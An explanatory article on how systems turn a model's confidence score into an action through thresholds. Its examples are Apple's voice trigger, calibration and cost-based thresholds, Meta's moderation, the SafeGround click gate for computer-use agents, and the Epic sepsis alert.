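# Acting on a model's confidence: thresholds, how they fail, and why safety-critical systems use several kinds of sensor

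## How a model's score becomes an action

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning model attaches to its output, intended to be higher when the output is more likely to be right. Many automated systems turn the score into an action by comparing it with a fixed value, called the threshold. If the score is above the threshold, a car brakes, a hospital system pages a nurse or a software agent clicks a button. The gate is the rule that makes the comparison and then allows the action, blocks it or passes it on. The fallback is what the system does after blocking an action, such as asking a person, running a stronger model or slowing down. A gate's error is either a false positive, where the system acts without cause, or a false negative, where it fails to act when it should have.

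The iPhone's voice trigger, whose design Apple published in October 2017, is a small but complete example. The microphone delivers 16,000 samples a second. Software divides them into frames of about a hundredth of a second and feeds about 20 frames at a time to a neural network, which outputs a probability for each of about 20 classes of sound, covering the pieces of "Hey Siri", silence and other speech. A single frame is weak evidence, since many words contain an "s". So a second step adds up the logarithms of those probabilities along the best path through the phrase, keeping the sounds in order and allowing for how long each one usually lasts. The sum is the confidence score, which peaks just after the speaker finishes the phrase. Siri activates if the peak exceeds the threshold.

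In practice, that is only the first of several checks. A small network (five layers of 32 units in the early versions) runs all day on a low-power chip. When its score clears the threshold, the main processor wakes and checks the same sound with a larger network, whose layers have 192 units. The phone also measures how much the voice differs from five phrases the owner recorded during set-up. Finally, a server runs the full speech recogniser and sends the phone back to sleep if the words were something else, such as "Hey Seriously".

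A score between a lower threshold and the normal one does not wake Siri, but it makes the detector more sensitive for a few seconds, so the user can wake Siri by repeating the phrase. Apple's iOS 17 version still uses layers: a permissive first detector, a stricter checker, and a last stage that analyses the whole utterance and can override the trigger.

### Where scores come from

The most common source of a confidence score is the softmax function, the last step of most classifiers. The network produces a raw number z_k for each class k, and softmax converts it into exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The results look like probabilities because they are positive and sum to one, but the formula guarantees this for any raw numbers. A network whose only classes are "dog" and "horse" will therefore produce two scores that sum to one even when given a photograph of a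 cat.

Object detectors attach a score of this kind to every box they draw around a possible pedestrian or car. Similarity scores, such as the voice comparison above, measure the distance between two lists of numbers and can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Developers usually get a confidence score from a language model in one of two ways. They can ask it to state a percentage, which it generates like any other text. They can also ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree, but this measures consistency, and the model may repeat the same wrong answer.

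None of these scores is automatically the probability that the model is right. For example, the outputs of Apple's sound network reflected how often each sound occurred in the training recordings, which had little to do with conditions in use. Apple's engineers had to correct for this before computing the score.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its scores agree with frequencies: of the outputs with a score of 0.8, about 80% are right. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) gives the formal version. Write Ŷ for the model's prediction, Y for the correct answer and P̂ for the score. Perfect calibration means

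P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

No real model's scores match its accuracy exactly. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to measure the gap. An evaluator divides the range of scores into bins of equal width and compares the average score in each bin with the share of outputs in that bin that were right. The invented figures below describe an overconfident model that chooses between two answers, so the score of its chosen answer never drops below 0.5.

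| Score | Outputs | Average score | Right | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 58 | 58% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 99 | 66% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 250 | 0.85 | 190 | 76% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.96 | 360 | 90% |

This kind of overconfidence is well documented in neural networks. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) reported that newer, more accurate networks no longer were. A simple fix called temperature scaling divides all the raw numbers by one constant before the softmax. The constant is chosen using labelled data that the model was not trained on.

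Recalibration has limits because calibration describes averages. A bin of predictions with 95% accuracy overall can contain a subgroup, such as night-time images, where accuracy is far lower. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances* applied temperature scaling to all its classifiers before searching for confident mistakes, to rule out poor calibration as the cause.

### Setting the threshold from costs

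Suppose the score really is a probability. Where should the threshold go? Let p be the probability that a case calls for action, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

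*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form, in which correct decisions may also have costs. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the system should act even on cases that are very probably nothing. For example, if a false alarm costs 1 and 100 cases each have p = 0.05, acting on all of them produces 95 false alarms on average, at a total cost of 95. Ignoring all of them produces five misses on average, at a total cost of 100.

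Software tends to default to a threshold of 0.5, whatever the errors cost. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for a widely used programming library, tests this default on data from 1,000 German credit applicants, where approving a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. On the test cases, the total cost was 232 with a threshold of 0.5 and 134 with a tuned threshold, using the same type of model and the same training data. A comment in the code cites Elkan for a theoretical threshold of 1/5, although his formula gives 1/6. The difference is small here, but with equal costs the same reasoning would give a threshold of 1, and the system would never act. The tutorial also tunes a threshold on the model's training data, and the result overfits. Tuning therefore requires separate labelled cases, and guaranteeing a lower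 error rate requires more of them.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In the tutorial's second example, card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount and refusing one gains €50, while refusing an honest payment loses €5 and approving one earns 2% of the amount. Refusing a payment of *a* euros is therefore the better choice when the probability of fraud exceeds (5 + 0.02*a*) / (55 + 1.02*a*). This threshold is about 8% for a €10 payment and 2.3% for a €1,000 payment, so no single fixed threshold is right for both.

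If scores are twice the true probability p and the threshold is 0.048, a case with a score of 0.06 clears the threshold even though its true probability is 0.03. Acting on that case has an expected loss of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for leaving it alone, so the system accumulates alarms that are not worth raising.

The damage is worse when the score measures confidence that an action is safe. If an agent's wrong click carries a loss of 20 and holding back from a right one carries a loss of 1, the threshold is 20/21, about 0.952. An output from the last row of the table, with a score of 0.96, passes. If that score were accurate, the expected loss would be 0.80 for clicking and 0.96 for holding back. But only 90% of such outputs are right, so the expected losses are actually 2.00 and 0.90. The formula is correct, but the score is six percentage points too high, so the gate allows a click with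 more than twice the expected loss of holding back.

Elkan discusses the milder case of naive Bayes classifiers, whose scores are too close to 0 and 1 but usually rank cases correctly. For these classifiers, he recommends experimentally finding the score that corresponds to the desired probability and using it as the threshold.

### Rare events

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a condition has a prevalence, or base rate, of 1 in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of true cases with a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are real, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. So only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are true. A prevalence this low is realistic. In scikit-learn's card data, 492 of 284,807 transactions, or 0.17%, were fraudulent.

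Elkan shows how to adjust a probability when the base rate changes. The rule converts the probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), then multiplies by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a common practice, and it gives a case a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 case in 1,000 is positive in use, the odds fall to 9 to 999 and the probability to about 0.9%. The rule assumes that the proportions of positives and negatives have changed but that the cases within each class look the same as before. Distribution shift, meaning any difference between the data behind a model or threshold and the data it is used on, has no such simple correction in general.

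Base rates also make error figures easy to misread. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at about 1 in 10 of the posts it removed, and the same mistakes at fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all posts. By the middle of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the share of removals that were correct at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so the share that were wrongful had barely changed on Facebook.

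### A third option: refer the case

A classifier can also decline to decide and refer the case, which specialists call the reject option. The engineer C. K. Chow analysed this option in 1970. Suppose either kind of error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c, with c below one half. If p is the probability that action is warranted, the expected loss is 1 − p for acting, p for ignoring and c for referring. Minimising expected loss gives two thresholds: act when p is above 1 − c, ignore when it is below c, and refer everything between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2, so the referral zone runs from 0.2 to 0.8. It also points out that the rule doesn't require an exact value of p. Whether p is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference, as long as it is certainly above 0.8.

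The same reasoning applies when errors have unequal penalties. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 20 for a miss and 0.3 for a referral, the system acts on scores above 0.7, ignores those below 0.015 and refers the rest. Without referral, it would use a single threshold of 0.048. The referral band is wide because referring has a lower expected penalty than acting or ignoring across most of the uncertain range.

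But Chow's rule has the same weakness as the cost formula. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule does poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors, and proposed separate thresholds for each class. Another approach uses measured error rates to choose the two thresholds that minimise total cost. This still requires knowing the costs, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that they are usually unknown. It proposes a method based on limits on how many cases may be rejected.

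Published designs often use round-number thresholds instead of deriving them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* describes systems that proceed automatically above 95% confidence, add checks between 70% and 95%, and place anything lower under close oversight. These figures are illustrative. According to the same page, badly placed thresholds can overwhelm reviewers or let uncertain cases through without review.

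A referral is also only as useful as the review that follows it. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence thresholds at which its software removed violent content from Israel and Gaza, accepting more wrongful removals in exchange for fewer misses. *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, concerns a video of the aftermath of a strike at or near that hospital. Software removed the video, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers gave a high score for a violation. The appeal was meant to be a fallback, but it relied on the same kind of evidence as the removal. Meta restored the video after the Board took up the case.

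In 2025 Meta raised its thresholds instead. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says this change, along with audits and extra signals, halved enforcement mistakes in the United States. Over the same period, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to increased sharing and partly to the effort to reduce mistakes.

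### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe a gate that lets some outputs through and holds others back. Coverage is the share of cases on which it lets the model's output through. Selective risk is the error rate among those. The invented table above gives both:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 24.3% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 18.9% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 15.4% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 10.0% |

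A designer who trusted the scores would expect a 4% error rate at the strictest setting. The actual rate is 10%, even though the gate sends 60% of the work to the fallback.

Recalibrating would correct the designer's expectations but would not improve the trade-off between accepting more outputs and letting through fewer errors. If a correction keeps the scores in the same order, the top 40% of outputs stay the same and include the same 40 errors. For this reason, Rabanser (2025) argues in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. A gate needs scores that separate right outputs from wrong ones, and often they do so only partly. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) note in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* that the scores of correct and false detections overlap considerably, so any threshold strict enough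 to remove false detections also discards real objects. In their method, the user first sets a requirement, such as keeping 95% of correct detections, and the method then removes as many false ones as that allows. On three driving datasets, it recognised 36–60% more failures than conventional approaches.

### Ground truth

Every figure so far depends on ground truth, which is the correct answer for a case, established independently of the model. Ground truth can arrive late, as when a borrower defaults years after the loan. It can also be expensive to collect. Apple needed thousands of hours of recordings without the trigger phrase to test for false alarms as rare as one a week, and it had native speakers record the phrase in kitchens, cars and restaurants.

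Sometimes the threshold itself prevents anyone from learning whether a decision was right. A bank does not find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Apple's system did not capture attempts that failed to wake Siri, which were the cases its engineers most wanted. They instead estimated the miss rate from activations just above the threshold and from a sample just below it, collected on development staff's devices.

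Human labels also drift. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows that the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow. A team that tuned its threshold against those labels would have been responding to a change in how content was reviewed.

A car deciding whether to brake has no ground truth to check against, but it can take a second measurement. That measurement can come from another modality, which is a physical way of sensing, such as camera, radar or lidar (ranging by laser). Redundancy means having more than one way to get the same information, and it is more useful the less often those ways fail together.

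## A computer-use agent that clicks only below a set level of uncertainty

A computer-use agent operates software as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking. It has no second kind of sensor, but its developers can mark the correct button on a set of screenshots in advance. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) uses such labels to set an uncertainty threshold below which clicks are accepted, with a statistical guarantee. The user chooses the largest tolerable share of wrong clicks, and the method searches for a threshold that keeps the accepted clicks within that limit.

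The underlying task is called GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. A model receives a screenshot and an instruction, such as "open the export settings", and outputs the coordinates of a point to click. The click is correct if the point falls inside the region an annotator drew around the target. The model outputs a point even when it is guessing. A wrong click is often harmless, because the agent can close the wrong menu and try again. On their project page, Wang and colleagues give unintended payments and deleted files as examples of mistakes that are harder to undo.

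### Ten clicks instead of one

SafeGround needs only the model's outputs, so it also works with models whose internals are closed. It runs the model ten times on the same screenshot, with some randomness in the output, and sorts the ten points into small patches of the screen. The density of a patch is the share of points that land in it. Patches with no more than 30% of the density of the fullest patch drop out, and neighbouring patches that remain merge into regions. Each region has a score S, the average density of its patches, and a share p, which is its score divided by the total over all M regions. The method then computes three quantities:

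- Ambiguity, 1 − (S₁ − S₂) / S₁, compares the two best regions.
- Dispersion, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log M, is the entropy of the shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1.
- Concentration deficit, 1 − Σ pᵢ², is low when one region dominates.

The uncertainty score is 0.2 times the ambiguity, plus 0.2 times the dispersion, plus 0.6 times the deficit. A higher score means less confidence, so the agent clicks when the score is at or below the threshold.

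If seven of the ten points land in one region and three in another some distance away, the ambiguity is 0.43, the dispersion 0.88 and the deficit 0.42, which gives a score of 0.51. An even split gives 0.70. A nine–one split gives 0.02, the same as ten out of ten, because the region with the stray point is dropped. With a single region, the ambiguity in this example is 0.1 and the other two terms count as zero. In the experiments, the agent clicked one of the ten points at random, so on a seven–three split it would choose the less popular region three times in ten.

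Repeated sampling can miss a mistake that the model makes every time. *BAMI*, a study of errors on the same benchmark, traces most of them to very high screen resolution, which makes clicks imprecise, and to interface elements that are easy to confuse. If the model confuses two buttons, the ten sampled points should split between them, but if it always clicks slightly to the left of a tiny icon, the points may cluster together.

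Even so, the score helps distinguish wrong clicks from right ones. When one wrong click and one right click are chosen at random from Holo1.5-7B, one of the six models tested, the wrong click has the higher uncertainty about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across the six models, this figure ranges from 63% to 82%. A score based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own output did worse on all four models that provided them, including Holo1.5-7B, where it reached 70%.

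### From labelled screenshots to a limit

Pick a threshold, and suppose that 100 labelled screenshots pass it and 25 of the resulting clicks are wrong. The observed error rate is 25%, but another 100 screenshots might have produced 20 errors or 32. How high could the true rate plausibly be? SafeGround uses a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934:

1. Assume that each accepted click is wrong with the same probability R, independently of the others.
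2. Compute the probability of seeing k errors or fewer among n accepted clicks, where k is the number actually observed. This is the sum of C(n, i) × Rⁱ × (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to k, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i clicks out of n.
3. Raise R until that probability falls to δ, the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion. SafeGround sets δ at 5%. The value of R at that point is the upper bound.
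4. Let the threshold pass if the upper bound is no higher than the user's limit, α.

The strictest limit in SafeGround's main results is an error rate of 34%. A threshold that produces 25 errors in 100 passes. If the true error rate were 34%, 25 or fewer errors would occur only 3.4% of the time. That is less than 5%, so the upper bound on the error rate (about 33%) is below the limit. A threshold that produces 26 errors would fail, because 26 or fewer would occur 5.4% of the time.

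The arithmetic is simplest when there are no errors at all. The sum then reduces to (1 − R)ⁿ, and the number of accepted cases needed is

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up.

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 accepted cases with no errors, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 29,956. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit. An agent that makes 100 clicks a day would make about one wrong click a day at a 1% error rate and about one every 100 days at 0.01%. If the sample contains errors, more cases are needed. For the 1% limit, the number rises from 299 to 473 with one error and to 628 with two.

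These numbers count accepted cases only. If the gate accepts 40% of cases, a developer needs about 750 labelled screenshots to get 299 accepted ones. The benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, contains 1,581 screenshots, each with an instruction. For the experiments with a fallback, Wang and colleagues used a fifth of them, about 316, to set the threshold. If the gate had accepted all 316 and every click had been right, the upper bound on the error rate would still have been 0.94%. Even an error-free run on the whole benchmark would not have been enough to show an error rate below 0.1%.

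Labelled problems are less useful when the confidence score is poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) simulated a model that is wrong 16% of the time and a user who wants an error rate of at most 12%. When the score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time, about 500 labelled problems were enough for a gate that accepts half the answers. When it did so only 66% of the time, 3,000 labelled problems were not enough.

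### Trying many thresholds on the same labels

The bound holds for one threshold, fixed before anyone looks at the labels. Developers rarely know a good threshold in advance, so they try many and keep the one that accepts the most. Each try has up to a 5% chance (δ = 0.05) of passing a threshold that is over the limit. With m independent tries of bad thresholds, the chance of at least one false pass can reach 1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. For 20 tries, that is 64%. Tries on the same data are far from independent, because a looser threshold accepts everything a stricter one does, so the real chance is lower, but it can still exceed 5%.

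*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which SafeGround cites, addresses this problem by treating each candidate threshold as a separate hypothesis and controlling the chance of even one false pass. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. Another is fixed-sequence testing, in which the developer orders the candidates before seeing the labels, tests each in turn at the full δ and stops at the first failure.

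Wang and colleagues' algorithm goes through every uncertainty score in the labelled set, computes the bound at the full 5% each time, continues after failures and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. Their proof covers only a single threshold fixed in advance, so it doesn't establish the claimed 95% guarantee, although the gate may well stay within its limit in practice.

How much would a correction cost? The calculations below assume 316 labelled cases and use a Bonferroni correction in every row after the first.

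| Thresholds tried | δ for each test | Errors allowed in 100 accepted clicks, limit 34% | Error-free cases needed, limit 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25 | 299 |
| 9 | 0.56% | 21 | 517 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 20 | 597 |
| 316 | 0.016% | 17 | 871 |

Trying every score as a threshold and correcting for the repeated tests takes about three times as many error-free labels as testing one threshold. Testing fewer thresholds reduces the number of labels needed. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) describes a binary search, which would need only nine tests on a set of this size. *ShiftGuard* (2026) fixes its candidates before using any labels and gives one guarantee that covers all of them. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans thresholds without a correction, much as SafeGround does, but explicitly claims no guarantee for the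 result.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division, but it stops immediately if it begins at the strictest threshold, which accepts a single case, because one correct answer is almost no evidence that the threshold meets the error limit. Balaji begins at the first threshold expected to accept enough cases to pass the test, and takes the candidate thresholds from the data used to train the score. With limits at three-quarters of each model's usual error rate, this raised average coverage from 5% under Bonferroni to 16%. An uncorrected scan also raised coverage in his experiments, from 21% to 43% at a looser limit, but he points out that it has no proof of validity.

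### The error rates SafeGround achieved

Over 100 random splits of the benchmark into calibration and test cases, the average error rate among accepted clicks stayed under the limit for every model tested. This is encouraging, but individual splits can exceed the limit even when the average does not. Under the guarantee, at most 5% of calibration sets should produce a gate that breaks the limit. Wang and colleagues plot means and standard deviations, which do not show how often this happened.

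The limits are very loose. The main results begin at 34% because some wrong clicks have low uncertainty scores, and no threshold can separate them from the right ones. For GTA1-7B, the model with the least informative score, the method found no valid threshold at 34%, 38% or 42%. Holo1.5-7B meets the 50% limit without any gate, since it is wrong on only 48% of cases. Its accuracy at that limit is the same as with no fallback, so coverage must have been at or near 100%.

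Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare gates with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. For Holo1.5-7B, an ideal gate could accept 52% of clicks with no errors. They attribute the shortfall of real gates to five sources: inherently ambiguous cases, a model too weak for the task, scores that rank answers in the wrong order, too few labels, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and distribution shift. More labels help only with the fourth. Their experiments suggest that ranking answers better requires a score that uses richer information about the input.

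### Passing hard cases to a stronger model

When the uncertainty is too high, SafeGround sends the screenshot to a larger model, Gemini-3-pro. Engineers call this a cascade. They use it partly because it costs less to have a small local model handle the easy clicks and run the expensive one only when needed. Gemini-3-pro alone was right on 53.28% of the test cases. The table gives the whole system's accuracy in per cent.

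| Small model | Alone | Limit 34% | Limit 42% | Limit 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.41 | 58.66 | 55.73 | 52.41 |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.69 | 55.18 | 53.60 | 49.17 |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.79 | 55.18 | 53.99 | 50.67 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.58 | 53.68 | 53.04 | 47.91 |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.45 | 53.44 | 52.02 | 47.35 |
| GTA1-7B | 46.88 | no valid threshold | no valid threshold | 49.96 |

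The best cascade beats both of its models, which is possible because they fail on different screenshots. But only 11 of the 27 combinations of model and limit that Wang and colleagues report, including those at limits of 38% and 46%, beat Gemini alone, and none does at 50%. They nevertheless describe the improvement over Gemini alone as consistent across a wide range of limits.

The limit also applies only to the small model's clicks, so Gemini's clicks go ahead unchecked. With Holo1.5-7B and a limit of 34%, the whole system is still wrong 41% of the time, so a user would be mistaken to read "34%" as the agent's error rate.

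Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, put a threshold on the second stage too. Their system uses a language model to judge whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and judges again. If it is still too uncertain, the system gives no verdict and flags the case for a person. The limit covers verdicts from both stages. With a limit of 20%, the search raised one judge's coverage from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries. The second threshold is useful because the extra evidence made judges less certain in 14–29% of cases. Their proof also assumes thresholds fixed in advance, but they acknowledge the problem and report a version with a Bonferroni correction.

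### What the guarantee assumes

Even with a correction, the guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, as if both were random draws from the same pool. SafeGround's tests meet this condition because they split one benchmark at random. An agent in real use encounters programs and redesigned websites that were not in the pool, and the guarantee does not cover them.

Changing how the agent uses the score has a similar effect. Suppose a developer sets the threshold using ordinary outputs, then has the model produce 32 candidates and keeps the one with the best score. The threshold is now applied only to outputs already selected for their scores. When Balaji tried this with answers to maths problems, the error rate among accepted answers was 1.12 to 1.52 times the limit in three of the four combinations of model and score he could measure.

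The limit also applies to the average error rate over all accepted clicks. A gate can meet a 34% limit even if 60% of the clicks it accepts on payment pages are wrong, as long as the error rate is low enough elsewhere. A wrong menu click and a wrong payment count equally. SafeGround's strictest reported limit, 34%, is also seven times the 4.8% chance of error that the cost formula allows when a wrong click is 20 times as bad as holding back. For irreversible actions, a developer would want a separate threshold set on labelled examples of such actions, or a rule that the agent always asks the user.

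The 95% refers to random variation between calibration samples, so up to one sample in 20 may produce a gate that breaks the limit. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the guarantee when they write on the project page that actions stay "strictly within that limit". Finding no valid threshold also counts as a success, because a gate that accepts nothing makes no errors. This can hide a high failure rate among the thresholds a method does find. In one of Balaji's simulations, with 78 labelled cases, a properly corrected method found a threshold in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those thresholds were over the limit, though usually by a small amount. The overall failure rate was still under 0.3%, well within the guarantee.

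### Language models' confidence in their own answers

Many agents have to rely on a language model's own confidence, and recent results suggest that this confidence supports only loose limits. Badshah and colleagues tested 32 combinations of judge, question set and answering model, measuring uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities the judge assigned to its verdict. With a limit of 5%, coverage was never above 21%, even with web search, and was close to zero for most combinations. With a limit of 20%, coverage ranged from 14% to 100%.

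Balaji studied seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters on school maths problems, using 67 to 158 labelled problems per model to set the threshold. One score summarised the probabilities the model gave to the words of its own solution. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. He set the error limit at three-quarters of each model's usual error rate. Coverage was highest for Qwen3.5-4B, averaging 11% with the first score and 39% with the probe. For the other six models, it averaged no more than 10% with either score. The probe's advantage suggests that a model's internal state contains information about its mistakes that its word probabilities lack. However, using a probe requires access to the model's internals.

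## Hospital scores: a sepsis alert and a breast-screening trial

A hospital alert also compares a score with a threshold, but it then sends a message to a nurse or doctor, who may ignore it. Whether the alert helps patients depends on both the score and how staff respond. The Epic Sepsis Model was running in hundreds of US hospitals before outside researchers published a large test of its accuracy. In Sweden, researchers tested a breast-cancer risk score in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

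### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death among hospital patients, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves their chances of survival. More than half of US hospitals use electronic record software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 to identify patients at risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the model with data on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

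The first version is a logistic regression. It multiplies each fact it uses from the patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score about every 20 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8. The operations committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). If the score were a true probability, a threshold of 6% would suit a hospital that considers a missed case about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

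### The 2021 external validation

External validation means testing a model on patients and in settings that were not used to develop it. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to medical AI for clinicians, calls it the minimum standard for clinical credibility. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. They based their definition of sepsis on the one Medicare, the US public insurer, uses to judge the quality of hospital care. Medicare's definition requires signs of inflammation and of failing organs within a few hours of each other. By the researchers' definition, 2,552 of the stays, or 7%, involved sepsis.

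With the threshold at 6, the model raised alerts in nearly 7,000 stays, or 18% of the total. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were right, was 12%. Among patients with no alert, about 5% had sepsis. Patients with an alert were therefore more likely to have sepsis, but staff who responded to an alert would find no sepsis about seven times out of eight.

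The study also measured how well the model ranks patients. The usual measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is how often a random patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Epic claimed 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, as McNemar reported, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. MedCity News (2021) misread this as classifying patients correctly 63% of the time. The AUROC covers all possible thresholds, and at the threshold the hospital used, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

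### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about which patients to count as having sepsis. In a University of Michigan statement, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A result from another hospital system fits this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83 for the same version of the model.

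The timing of the scores matters even more. Kamran and colleagues evaluated the first version on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of them with sepsis, using the highest score from each stay. They varied which scores they included.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
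| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before treatment began, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the criteria. The model's first version uses antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspects sepsis and prescribes them can raise the score and set off an alert for a condition the doctor already suspects. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the model's inputs.

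Some of the drop occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that leakage accounts for part of the difference.

A score this weak can still help if it makes someone act sooner. ContagionLive reported on a randomised trial by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues in which patients received antibiotics a little under an hour earlier. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so the result applies to the whole arrangement, not the score alone. An observational study by Burgin and colleagues, which Kamran's team cites, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Evidence on deaths is more limited. Cull and colleagues reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after the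 alert was introduced, but they compared patients before and after. Dutta and colleagues point out that a hospital paying more attention to sepsis may also diagnose more mild cases, which by itself lowers the death rate.

### A second version, with a different threshold at every hospital

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

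That study covered 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four US health systems, each of which had adapted the model to its own patients. The researchers identified sepsis cases using the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a culture of blood or another body fluid, antibiotics, and worsening organ function, all close together in time. To compare the sites fairly, they looked for the threshold at which the model caught 60% of cases.

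| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, the old version's positive predictive value was between 7% and 14%, and its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84. But the thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. Michigan missed 40% of cases at a threshold of 14, and would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37.

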